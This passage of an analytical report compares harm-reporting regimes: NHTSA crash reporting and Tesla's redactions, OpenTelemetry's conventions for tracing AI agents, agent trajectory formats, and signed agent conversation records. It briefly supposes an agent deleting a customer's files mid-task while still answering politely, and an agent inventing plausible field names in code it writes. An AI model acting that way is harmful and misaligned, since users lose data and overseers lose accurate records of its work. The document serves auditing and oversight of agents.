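Differences in telemetry also distort the counts. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose vehicles send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. If two carmakers each had 100 reportable crashes, and one learned of 90 while the other learned of 20, the first would appear more than four times as dangerous only because it had better monitoring. This affects Level 2 cars most, since private owners drive them. Robotaxi companies run their own fleets and generally hear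 about crashes quickly.

Even good telemetry can fail in the worst crashes. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal told NHTSA that a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, and that this had reportedly happened in several fatal Tesla crashes. The order requires a company to act on customers' complaints, lawsuits and news stories as well as telemetry, whether or not it believes the claims.

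Tesla's late crash reports show how a reporting duty can fail inside a company. In August 2025, Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla had filed reports on several crashes months after they happened, and that Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 100 reports with possible delays. NHTSA asked when Tesla first knew of each crash, what outages had affected its systems, and why it had not reported a crash that, according to a newspaper, killed four people. NHTSA found the late reports by comparing crash dates with filing dates. It cannot use that method to find crashes that Tesla never reported, and it had to rely on the newspaper for the unreported crash.

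An early report may also stay incomplete. A company whose telemetry shows that an airbag went off may not know whether anyone was hurt. It must send an update if it learns more, but it doesn't have to seek out that information. NHTSA expects updates for only 9% of Level 2 reports and 4% of the five-day reports on automated driving systems.

Companies have sometimes selected the wrong system type on the form, reporting Level 2 crashes as automated driving crashes or the reverse, and NHTSA is asking them to correct these entries. A crash can also produce duplicates, because one report may have several versions and two companies may both file if each knows something different. NHTSA tries to link these reports with an incident number it assigns after they arrive, but the link may fail if a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. E2B reduces this risk by requiring the first sender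 to create the number and everyone else to keep it, though neither system works when two reports are made independently.

Companies can also publish safety figures based on their own definitions. According to the senators, Tesla counts a crash against its Full Self-Driving software, a Level 2 system, only if the software was on within five seconds of impact. If a driver takes control 12 seconds before a crash, NHTSA counts the crash but Tesla does not. The senators want NHTSA to collect data on mileage, fleet size and some non-crash events, such as robotaxis blocking ambulances.

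### Who may keep the story secret

The order lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions it was built to handle), and the narrative, where readers would learn what happened. NHTSA ruled out such claims for everything else, reasoning that police reports and existing crash databases already make that kind of information public.

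For most of a year, Tesla withheld the narratives of all its robotaxi crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* notes that no other operator of automated driving systems did this. Tesla argued in court that rivals could use crash data to judge how well its hardware and software worked, The Drive reported. Tesla separately sought confidentiality for its answers about the late reports. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) said that publication would reveal what data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents, and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand.

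Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Congress in 2023 that the redactions seemed to go beyond confidential business information, according to Torque News. The senators asked why NHTSA, which can reject a company's confidentiality claim, had not rejected Tesla's. NHTSA responds to such complaints by saying that federal law forbids it to release business secrets and that it keeps reviewing what companies have marked confidential.

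Courts have ruled both for and against disclosing crash data. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not withhold data that carmakers and tyre makers submit under a different law (Reporters Committee, *Federal Appeals Court Says "Early Warning" Accident Data Must Be Released*, 2008). But when The Washington Post sued for Tesla's records under the current order, a judge found that the narratives and version data were confidential because releasing them would harm Tesla competitively. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) also reports that NHTSA had not shown that disclosing whether each car was inside its design conditions would cause such harm.

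Tesla published all 17 robotaxi narratives the following month anyway. They cover crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026, and sorting them by what happened gives this count:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the car, usually from behind | 8 |
| The automated system touched an object or parked vehicle | 6 |
| A remote operator drove the car into something | 2 |
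| A dog ran into the car | 1 |

These are Tesla's own accounts, and nobody outside the company has checked them against video. Still, the total alone had made the system look worse than the narratives do. Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy, argued that Tesla had damaged its own reputation. The narratives also included a risk that was not apparent from the total. In both remote-operator crashes, the car had got stuck, and the operator took over and drove it into a fence or a barricade.

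According to Electrek (2026), a third such crash, in Houston, became public in July 2026 because a structured field on the form showed that a person had been driving remotely. Tesla could not have marked that field confidential. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over, so three crashes could mean a serious problem or a rare mistake.

### A slow international format and a quick national order

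ICH had to get regulators and companies from several regions to agree, and each regulator then chose its own date. Industry took part but could not stop the reporting duty, because national laws imposed it separately. NHTSA, by contrast, wrote its crash order alone and required companies to report crashes they learned of ten days or more after receiving it. When carmakers asked this year for five business days instead of five calendar days, NHTSA refused.

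Acting alone let NHTSA collect data while the technology was still new, but it also made the terms easy to change. A drug company that stopped using E2B in one country would still need it in others. The crash order applies only in the US, and a later administration could withdraw it. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes speculation in early 2025 that the order would soon be withdrawn. The current version runs for three years from April 2025. In May 2026, NHTSA announced plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would be harder to withdraw, but had not yet published a proposed text.

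## OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents

Drug companies and carmakers report harm in a set format because regulators require it. No regulator requires companies to use OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for AI agents, so it has to spread through customer demand, like the rest of the project.

The vocabulary is a set of semantic conventions, which are meant to keep traces consistent. OpenTelemetry (2026) gives the example of a web request, which should look the same in every trace even if people working separately wrote the instrumentation in different languages. The existing names didn't suit model calls, which involve prompts, tool requests and token counts. Agent frameworks, the software kits for building agents, also handled instrumentation differently. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes some that had it built in and others that relied on outside monitoring tools.

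OpenTelemetry formed a working group on generative AI in April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). The group set out to describe single model calls and later added agents, tools and workflows.

### The operations and their fields

The field names specific to AI start with "gen_ai". One of them, gen_ai.operation.name, records what kind of step a span describes. These are the main values for agents:

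| Operation | What the span describes |
|---|---|
| chat | One call to a model |
| create_agent | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service |
| invoke_agent | Giving an agent a task, from the request to the final answer |
| execute_tool | One use of a tool, such as a web search |
| invoke_workflow | One run of a fixed sequence of steps |

An agent chooses its next step, while a workflow follows steps that a programmer set in advance. An engineer would start with the code when debugging a workflow, but with the model's inputs and outputs when debugging an agent.

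For the two agent operations, OpenTelemetry always requires only the operation and the provider. A library must also add the agent's name, version and identifier if it has them, and the error type if the step failed. OpenTelemetry only recommends recording token counts, the reason the model stopped and the exact model that answered. A span can therefore comply with the conventions while recording little more than that someone invoked an agent at a certain provider.

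The provider and the model have separate fields because several companies may serve the same model, as OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure both do with GPT-4o. The requested model and the model that responded also have separate fields, because a request for "gpt-4o" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", and an investigator would want to know which.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside software. Under OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions, the agent passes the W3C trace header to the tool's server, so the server's span appears beneath the agent's. If another library has already recorded the tool call, the MCP library should add its details to that span rather than create a duplicate.

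### A trace of one customer question

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent about a late parcel. The agent calls a model at OpenAI, looks up the order and calls the model again to write a reply. Here are the main fields of the trace, with made-up values:

```
invoke_agent order-helper                            4.9 s
│   gen_ai.operation.name = invoke_agent
│   gen_ai.provider.name = openai
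│   gen_ai.agent.name = order-helper
│   gen_ai.conversation.id = conv-0391
│
├── chat example-model                               1.8 s
│       gen_ai.operation.name = chat
│       gen_ai.provider.name = openai
│       gen_ai.request.model = example-model
│       gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 10000
│       gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens = 9000
│       gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 40
│       gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
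│
├── execute_tool find_order                          0.6 s
│       gen_ai.operation.name = execute_tool
│       gen_ai.tool.name = find_order
│
└── chat example-model                               2.3 s
        gen_ai.operation.name = chat
        gen_ai.provider.name = openai
        gen_ai.request.model = example-model
        gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 10200
        gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens = 10000
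        gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 90
        gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
```

The first model call ended because the model generated a tool call, and the second because its answer was complete. In the first call, 9,000 of the 10,000 input tokens came from the provider's cache, which stores text that the agent sends repeatedly, such as its instructions. Providers usually charge less for cached tokens.

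An engineer can see from the trace that the model calls took 4.1 of the 4.9 seconds, but it doesn't contain the customer's question, the order number or the reply.

### Rules for prompts and outputs

That text is missing because recording it is opt-in, which is also why the order is missing from the visa trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes recording the definitions of the agent's tools opt-in, and warns that messages are likely to contain personal information. An early version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, let libraries capture prompts as long as users could turn this off.

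A company that wants to keep message text can put it on the span, where engineers can read it beside the timings. However, anyone else with access to the traces can read it too, and long messages may exceed the monitoring system's size limits. The company can instead store the text separately and put only a link on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, because the separate store can have its own access rules and deletion dates. The company could then keep token counts for years but delete messages after 30 days, after which investigators could no longer read them.

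Even the setting that turns on content capture varies. In May, Greptime called it OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT and gave the value "true". *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) omits "MESSAGE" from the name and lists four values. A guide from the monitoring company Coralogix sets TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT for a library that traces Claude. A company that mixes libraries could easily record prompts from one model and not from another.

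### From version 1.37 to a separate repository

The conventions have changed in every release since version 1.37. Greptime lists the changes up to version 1.41, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) covers the move that followed.

| Version | Main changes for AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New way to record chat history; gen_ai.provider.name replaces gen_ai.system |
| 1.38 | A record for evaluation scores; more detail on tools |
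| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | Spans for document retrieval; counts of cached tokens; a guide to counting Anthropic's input tokens |
| 1.41 | invoke_workflow; counts of reasoning tokens; separate forms of invoke_agent for local and remote agents |
| 1.42 | Move to a separate repository, June 2026 |

Before version 1.37, a library recorded each message as a separate event, so a long conversation produced many events that were hard to combine. Three fields now hold the instructions, the input messages and the output messages.

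To protect existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry told libraries that used version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep emitting the old names by default and let users opt in to the newest ones. Two companies running the same release of a library can therefore store the provider under different field names if only one has opted in. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, part of a Chinese-language series on monitoring agents with Google Cloud, warns that a dashboard that filters on a renamed field may lose data without reporting an error.

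OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for its AI conventions on 5 May 2026, and by late that month it had 123 open issues (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The move lets the AI conventions change on their own schedule. The old documentation page now contains only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, directing readers to the new repository.

The conventions are not stable. Wang checked the new repository on 21 August and found the status "Development" and no official release. On 4 December Holloran still found everything there under "Development", which means that field names can change. These findings conflict with Business Tech Navigator's report that the working group had released a stable specification there. Some of the confusion may come from the old definitions, which are labelled "deprecated" only because they moved.

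At least one name seems to have changed this year. OpenTelemetry's spring text uses the name gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens for tokens written to a cache, whereas Holloran's December code has "cache_write" in place of "cache_creation".

### One field name, two token counts

Tools can use the same field name and still count different things. Under the conventions, gen_ai.usage.input_tokens should include cached tokens. OpenAI's count includes them, but Anthropic's leaves them out and reports them separately. As Holloran points out, a library that copies each provider's figure unchanged into the shared field will make a heavily cached Claude call look almost free.

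Suppose the shop sends 1,000 calls like the first one in the trace to OpenAI and another 1,000 to Anthropic. Each has 10,000 input tokens, of which 9,000 come from the cache. Both providers charge $3 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. These prices are hypothetical, and the example ignores output. The true input cost is the same at both:

1 million × $3 per million + 9 million × $0.30 per million = $5.70

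A dashboard that follows the conventions would calculate it like this:

cost = (input tokens − cached tokens) × full price + cached tokens × cached price

The table shows the results if the library copies the providers' figures without adjusting them.

| For 1,000 calls | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Figure copied into input_tokens | 10 million | 1 million |
| Cached tokens | 9 million | 9 million |
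| Cost if the dashboard ignores caching | $30.00 | $3.00 |
| Cost by the formula above | $5.70 | −$21.30 |
| True cost | $5.70 | $5.70 |

Someone would notice a negative bill, but the $3 in the third row is more dangerous because it looks plausible and suggests that Anthropic costs a tenth as much as OpenAI.

The library should add Anthropic's cached tokens before it fills in the shared field, but an analyst can't tell from the input count whether it did. An analyst who wrongly assumes it didn't will add the 9 million again and get a total of 19 million. OpenTelemetry's guide to Anthropic's counts first appeared in version 1.40, and some libraries still emit version 1.36 by default, which predates it.

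Other fields have similar problems. When a model finishes normally, OpenAI's API gives the reason as "stop" and Anthropic's gives it as "end_turn". Holloran's code copies Anthropic's value into the shared field unchanged, so a search for "stop" would miss every Claude call.

Timings can differ as well. A model call's span should cover automatic retries. If a provider rejects a request and the software waits ten seconds before a second attempt that takes two, the span should last about 12 seconds. If the library starts a new span for each attempt, the successful call will appear to have taken two seconds, though the user waited about 12.

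### OpenInference and OpenLLMetry

Companies that needed to trace model calls before 2024 had to invent their own naming conventions. Traceloop, a monitoring start-up, built OpenLLMetry as an extension of OpenTelemetry. The release history in *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions Extension for Large Language Models* (2023) begins on 14 September 2023, seven months before the working group formed, and lists 25 releases through the end of March 2024. Arize AI, which sells tools for monitoring and testing AI, developed OpenInference.

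Both send their data over OpenTelemetry's protocol, so a monitoring system can receive spans from either. Whether it can make sense of them depends on the names. These are some of the names each vocabulary has used:

| Information | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference | OpenLLMetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of step | gen_ai.operation.name | openinference.span.kind | traceloop.span.kind |
| Model | gen_ai.request.model | llm.model_name | gen_ai.request.model |
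| Input tokens | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens | llm.token_count.prompt | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens |
| Messages to the model | gen_ai.input.messages | llm.input_messages | gen_ai.prompt |

OpenLLMetry is closer to the official vocabulary and is moving towards it. Its library for Claude is named opentelemetry-instrumentation-anthropic, although it doesn't come from the OpenTelemetry project. In Coralogix's guide, users of this library set both the option for the latest conventions and Traceloop's own switch for recording content.

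OpenInference differs more, so Arize AI's software has an option to write the gen_ai fields alongside its own, which lets old dashboards keep working and other companies' tools read the same spans. Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes a test in which OpenInference's libraries call mock model services and a checking tool lists which official fields appear and which are missing. Duplicate fields make each span larger, but they let a vendor change field names gradually.

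OpenTelemetry has so far avoided a repeat of the split between OpenTracing and OpenCensus. Arize AI and Traceloop can adopt its common names while keeping their products and customers.

### Products that emit and read the conventions

Anthropic began sending traces directly from its platform on 14 October 2026, in a public beta. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) covers its hosted agents, its main programming interface and its software kits. For the first two, a customer enters a destination in the console, and Anthropic then sends spans for each agent turn, model call and tool use to that destination. The software kits send spans automatically.

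Anthropic states that its traces follow the conventions and names 12 compatible products, including Datadog, Grafana Cloud, Honeycomb, Splunk and one from Arize AI. Daws (2026), in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces*, reports that another joined the list in November. But the conventions have no stable release, so customers can't tell from Anthropic's statement which field names to expect next year.

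Coverage also varies between Anthropic's own products. Tracing in Claude Code, its programming agent, is in beta and off by default, and users must set two switches to turn it on. The monitoring company Fiddler warns that these traces may change between versions and don't include the model's responses or the tools' inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes a full audit trail, with prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents, for Anthropic's enterprise customers who use Claude in Microsoft's office programs.

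Microsoft both emits and reads this kind of data. Its subsidiary GitHub sends traces and metrics from the Copilot programming agent, according to Tech Adventures in Business Central's *"Dev X used 200k tokens with Opus" is not telemetry* (2026). Copilot's command-line and editor versions used to emit quite different signals, but a shared foundation has since made them consistent. *Monitor Every GenAI Token with Grafana and Azure Monitor* (Bertram, 2026) shows how to send gen_ai spans to Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service.

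A customer can record its calls to OpenAI's models from its own side. Greptime calls OpenTelemetry's Python library for OpenAI the most mature of the AI instrumentation packages, and one line of code turns it on. The conventions have three provider values for Google's models, one for each of two services and a general one for when the library can't identify the service it is calling. An analyst measuring Google's share of model calls has to add up all three.

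Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* offers agent sessions in the format of OpenTelemetry's protocol, which doesn't dictate the field names.

Some monitoring products depend on those names. OpenSearch's *Instrument Agent with OpenTelemetry* explains that its Agent Health dashboard sorts spans by gen_ai.operation.name and puts any span without a recognized value in a general category. A tool call recorded under a private name would therefore appear in that category instead of being labeled as a tool call. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents* likewise asks customers to send data that follows the conventions so that they can use its timeline of agent sessions.

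A product's place in the system also limits what it can emit. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway that forwards a company's requests to model providers. The gateway can record each request, but not a tool the agent runs on its own machine. If the shop recorded only gateway traffic, the trace above might show two model calls with an unexplained 0.6-second gap between them.

### Agents that write the instrumentation

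Someone has to write and maintain instrumentation for every agent framework, and the frameworks keep changing. In November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described a trial in which a team of AI agents did much of this work:

1. The agents inspect a framework and look for places where its code can emit telemetry.
2. They propose a plan that matches the framework's operations to the conventions.
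3. Engineers review the plan.
4. The agents write the code and run it.
5. Weaver, OpenTelemetry's schema tool, checks the telemetry that comes out.
6. Engineers review the finished change before accepting it.

The automatic check matters because an agent could write code that runs without errors but uses a plausible, invented field name. Weaver has the official list of fields, so it can spot an unknown name or a token count stored as text. Arize AI's test also uses Weaver, and OpenTelemetry's new repository has a table showing how well its Python reference implementations comply. The conventions therefore already have something close to a conformance test, which CEE never had, even though they are still in development.

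Weaver would be less likely to catch the error in the token example, because 1,000 and 10,000 are both valid whole numbers and only someone who knew the size of the prompt could tell which was right. A test could catch it by sending a fixed prompt to an imitation of Anthropic's service, with a known number of cached tokens, and comparing the recorded total with the expected one. Someone would have to write such a test for each provider and each field with a disputed meaning.

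If agents can do this work reliably, they will weaken one of the original reasons to share instrumentation. The vendors in the earlier example each saved 310 engineer-weeks a year by splitting the work, and would save less if agents did most of it. But they would still benefit from common names, because agents would also make it easier to produce many incompatible vocabularies.

### What vendors gain, and whether to freeze the fields

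Monitoring vendors want data they don't have to translate. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) includes a step to convert differing AI schemas before the data reaches its product. Each new vocabulary adds to that work, and each renamed field can break the conversion. Customers have the same problem on a smaller scale. The engineer behind Tech Adventures in Business Central built a private link to Claude Code and Copilot before finding that both already emitted OpenTelemetry data. The engineer abandoned the link to avoid repairing it whenever a vendor renamed an event.

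For model vendors, traces help sell agents to large companies. Anthropic advises customers to review an agent's traces and widen its access as it proves reliable, and an agent with more access will probably do more paid work. In the adoption condition from the first section, these vendors lose little lock-in (*l*) because they make money from models, not from storing traces. Their exposure (*x*) is also small, since the traces go to the customer rather than the public and leave out most content by default. Greptime cites a survey by Elastic in which 89% of companies using OpenTelemetry in production called vendors' compliance with it very important or critical. Elastic has an interest in this result because it sells monitoring software, but the result is consistent with how quickly vendors have added support.

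None of them wants to declare a bad design stable. Changing a stable field can break every dashboard that uses it, and OpenTelemetry prefers to save such changes for major releases. In October OpenTelemetry (2026) previewed version 3.0 of its Java instrumentation, which makes the stable conventions for databases and code the default. If the working group had declared version 1.36 stable, users might still have to use a separate event for each chat message.

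Several parts of the vocabulary are also very new. The group added the invoke_workflow operation in version 1.41, and the repository had a "plan" operation by August. Fngi considers the terms for single model calls fairly mature, but not those for how several agents work together. Freezing the vocabulary now could lock in names for arrangements that developers abandon within a year.

Delaying a stable release also causes problems. Dash0 reported that some large companies forbid beta software, so those companies may not adopt the conventions until they are stable. Others have already built on names that can change without notice. The longer the delay, the harder it becomes to switch to a better design, because the rule that keeps old libraries on version 1.36 entrenches outdated names further every month.

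OpenTelemetry could stabilise the vocabulary in parts, because each field has its own stability status. The tables for agent spans already mix stable general fields, such as the server's address and the error type, with AI fields that are still in development. The operation, provider, model and token fields for a single model call seem ready to be marked stable, provided that the rule on cached tokens becomes stable with them and has a test. Greptime, which follows the specification closely, already considers the specification's core concepts settled. The conventions for workflows, planning and teams of agents could stay in development until more products have used them.

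## Trajectory formats, signed records and what vendors withhold

OpenTelemetry's agent spans leave out most of what an agent read and wrote. That suits engineers who track cost and speed, but people who train, evaluate or investigate agents usually need the full trajectory. Several projects now offer shared formats for trajectories. The most popular has gained users quickly, partly because converters can read the files an agent already saves without the vendor's help. But converters can't recover text that the vendor left out, which often includes the agent's reasoning.

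### Why timed steps are not enough

A span might record that an agent called a tool named find_order and that the call took 0.6 seconds. Someone who wants to train another model to do the same job needs the order number the agent sent, the result the tool returned and the reply the agent then wrote, because the model learns by imitating that text.

Evaluators also need the content because an agent can delete a customer's files halfway through a task and still finish with a correct, polite answer. *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark, therefore tests judgements of complete runs instead of single prompts or final answers. It notes that real runs can be expensive, sensitive or unsafe to collect in bulk, which is one reason researchers generate artificial ones.

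Investigators want to know which earlier item led to an action: the user's instruction, a web page or something in the agent's memory. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) describes agent software that saves these items variously as tool calls, dialogue, memory records or logs, which makes it hard to apply one method to all of them. It turns every run into an ordered list of items, each with a role field and a content field. This makes runs comparable but flattens tool arguments into plain text, so a program that needs one argument has to extract it from that text.

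### Four formats for different readers

The main proposals keep more structure than that. Each serves a different reader.

| Format | Sponsor | Main purpose | Basic fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) | Harbor, a framework for evaluating and improving agents | Debugging, evaluation and training | Format version, agent, numbered steps |
| Agent Trajectory Observability Format (ATOF) | NVIDIA | A live event record for later inspection | Kind of event, format version, identifier, parent, time, name |
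| Trajectory | Letta, which makes a coding agent | Helping agents learn from past sessions | A description of the session, then messages, reasoning, tool calls and results |
| Agent Trace | Cursor, which makes a code editor | Recording which lines of code AI wrote | Format version, identifier, time, files |

Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* defines a file that records one run as a numbered list of steps, each attributed to the system, the user or the agent. An agent's step can also hold reasoning text, tool calls, their results, token counts and cost. Later versions added fields for the numerical codes of individual tokens, which reinforcement learning (training by reward) can use. Harbor supplies a validator that tests whether a file conforms to the format's structure, including whether the steps count up from 1 and tool results refer to actual calls. A file could still pass if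 a recorder dropped a step and renumbered the rest.

NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Observability Format (ATOF) Core Specification* defines a format that records events as they happen, one JSON object per line. Each piece of work produces a start event and an end event with the same identifier. If the agent crashes halfway through a tool call, the start event has no matching end event, and an investigator can see what the agent was doing at the time. NVIDIA gives "lossless replay" as the main purpose, but the field for the content is optional and has no fixed layout, and NVIDIA's example leaves it empty. Version 0.1 also lacks a standard field for whether a step succeeded, though NVIDIA may add one later.

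Letta's format is for agents that read old sessions to build up a memory, so it leaves out as much as possible. Letta's *Trajectory* (2026) compares the number of tokens needed to store the same coding sessions from two products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex:

| Format | Claude Code sessions | Codex sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The product's own files | 951,115 | 3,919,385 |
| ATIF | 835,187 | 2,371,530 |
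| Trajectory, full tool results | 211,923 | 1,938,450 |
| Trajectory, default | 170,934 | 727,516 |

At a hypothetical $3 per million tokens, reading the Codex sessions would cost $11.76 in their original form and $2.18 in Letta's default form. Most of the saving for Claude Code comes from removing duplicates and bookkeeping. For Codex, a large part comes from shortening long tool results, which removes 62% of the tokens left after the bookkeeping is removed. Shortening the results is reasonable if an agent needs only the gist of a session, but an investigator might need a line that Letta's software cut.

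Despite its name, Agent Trace records which model wrote which lines of code, not the run that produced them. Suppose an engineer finds a bug in line 50 of a file. The version history identifies the change that last touched that line, and the Agent Trace record for that change shows that a certain model wrote lines 42 to 67. The record can optionally link to the conversation that produced those lines, but the conversation itself stays on the vendor's servers or wherever else the tool keeps it.

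Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) specifies a schema that accepts only two-part version numbers, such as "1.0", but its complete examples all use "0.1.0". A strict validator would reject even the example labelled as a minimal valid record. That example also omits the code revision, without which its line numbers have no fixed meaning. The version mismatch was in the January text and was still there in November, though anyone who built a serious implementation would probably have run into it in the first test.

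### One run in two formats

The shop's late-parcel query from the previous section can show what a conversion to ATIF keeps. In this version, which uses made-up values, the order lookup fails once and the software retries it. NVIDIA's *Module atif* gives the rules for turning the resulting events into ATIF steps.

| Seconds | Event in NVIDIA's software | Result in ATIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Agent starts | Skipped |
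| 0.1 | First model call starts | Step 1: the customer's question |
| 1.9 | First model call ends | Step 2: the agent's request to use find_order |
| 1.9 | Tool starts | Skipped, because step 2 already has the request |
| 2.2 | Mark: second attempt | Skipped |
| 2.5 | Tool ends | The result, added to step 2 |
| 2.5 | Second model call starts | No new user step |
| 4.8 | Second model call ends | Step 3: the agent's reply |
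| 4.9 | Agent ends | Skipped |

In ATOF, the event at 2.5 seconds, when the tool ends, looks like this:

```
{
  "kind": "scope", "scope_category": "end", "atof_version": "0.1",
  "uuid": "019a9f3e-1c44-7b10-9d52-6a0f3c8e2b71",
  "parent_uuid": "019a9f3e-14a8-7e23-8b6d-2f91d0c4a5e8",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-20T10:00:02.500Z",
  "name": "find_order", "attributes": ["remote"], "category": "tool",
  "category_profile": {"tool_call_id": "call_1"},
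  "data": {"result": "At the depot since Monday"}
}
```

In ATIF, the same result sits inside the step that asked for it:

```
{
  "step_id": 2, "source": "agent", "model_name": "example-model", "message": "",
  "tool_calls": [{"tool_call_id": "call_1", "function_name": "find_order",
                  "arguments": {"order": "5512"}}],
  "observation": {"results": [{"source_call_id": "call_1",
                               "content": "At the depot since Monday"}]}
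}
```

The conversion turns nine events into three steps. It keeps the question, the tool's name and arguments, the result, the reply and the identifier "call_1", which links the result to the request. NVIDIA can also save the nesting and the start and end times, but only in an optional field with its own layout, which other companies' tools may ignore. The mark for the second attempt is lost, and converting the file back would not restore it. That hardly matters for a parcel query, but if the tool had been taking a payment and the retry had charged the customer twice, the ATIF file might show only one payment.

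Some converters stop rather than lose content. According to its documentation, NVIDIA's *nat.atof.scripts.atof_to_atif_converter* raises an error if a model call contains data it can't interpret, rather than silently dropping the data. The ATIF converter for Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing agents' behaviour, also rejects some files, including those that contain images, continue an earlier run or refer to a second agent's run. An investigator with a run by a team of agents could therefore have a valid ATIF file that Docent can't open.

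### What pooled runs are worth

The Agent Data Protocol (ADP) is another shared format, and its paper includes an experiment on how useful trajectories are as training data. Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025) argued in *Agent Data Protocol* that academics rarely train agents on large collections of runs because every dataset uses its own format. ADP represents a run as alternating actions and observations. An action can be a tool call, code or a message, and an observation can be text or a web page. Each tool call or piece of code can include an explanation.

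They converted 13 public datasets, with about 1.3 million runs in total, and used a sample to train open models from the Qwen family. One test was SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real software bugs. These are the shares of bugs fixed with the SWE-Agent software, next to published results for models trained only on SWE-smith, a dataset of bug-fixing runs:

| Model size | Untrained on agent runs | SWE-smith only | ADP mixture |
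|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.4% | 15.2% | 20.2% |
| 14 billion | 2.0% | – | 34.4% |
| 32 billion | 2.2% | 40.2% | 40.3% |

Training on agent runs clearly helped a lot. Pooling 13 datasets added five points for the smallest model and almost nothing for the largest. The case for pooling is stronger in tests where Song and colleagues directly compared training on a single dataset with training on a mixture. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.3% before training, 0.6% after training on a single dataset and 9.1% after training on the mixture. The variety seems to have kept the model from losing skills that the single dataset didn't cover.

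The figure of 1.3 million runs is also less impressive than it sounds, because more than four-fifths of them come from one synthetic dataset whose runs average only 1.3 rounds. The bug-fixing runs that resemble real agent work average 16 to 27 rounds, but there are fewer than 20,000 of them.

ADP's common format saved work. Song and colleagues and outside contributors wrote 4,892 lines of code to convert the 13 datasets into ADP, and about 230 more to convert ADP for three agent programs. Without it, each program would have needed its own converter for every dataset, or about 14,700 lines in total if those converters were equally long. For 100 programs, the estimates are 12,592 lines with ADP and 489,200 without. As with OpenTelemetry's instrumentation, the net effort of conversion (*c*) is negative for anyone who would otherwise do the work alone.

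### Signing a record

A trajectory file is easy to edit, so an investigator has reason to doubt one supplied by the company under investigation. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a format for digitally signed records. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

The record itself resembles the other formats. It must have a version, an identifier and a session. The session must name the model and its provider and list the entries in order. Each entry is a message, a tool call, a tool result, reasoning or a system event, such as a change of permissions. Another field names the recording tool separately from the agent that did the work.

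To sign the record, the recording tool puts it in an envelope with four parts:

| Part | Content | Protected by the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Protected header | Who issued the record and how they signed it | Yes |
| Payload | The record | Yes |
| Unprotected header | A summary with the session, vendor and start time | No |
| Signature | A value computed from the first two parts with a private key | – |

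Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a single character of the record has changed. Someone could alter the summary without causing the check to fail, so a careful reader would compare the summary with the record. The payload can be in a vendor's private format, so companies could adopt the signature without making their records easier to compare.

Suppose the agent in the visa case had produced a signed record of its run, and someone later deleted the entry for submitting the form. The signature would no longer match, so an investigator would know the record had changed. But if the recording tool had left out that entry before signing, the record would pass the check. A valid signature proves that someone holding a particular key signed this exact text. It doesn't prove that the text is complete or true, or that its timestamps are right, because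 the signer supplies those too. The signer can also claim later that someone stole the key.

Birkholz and colleagues state most of these limits in the draft and recommend an outside service that keeps a permanent log of signed records and issues dated receipts. The company then couldn't backdate a record or deny having issued it. The best check on completeness is probably a second record from someone with different interests. In the visa case, the State Department's servers would have logged the submissions whatever the developer's file contained.

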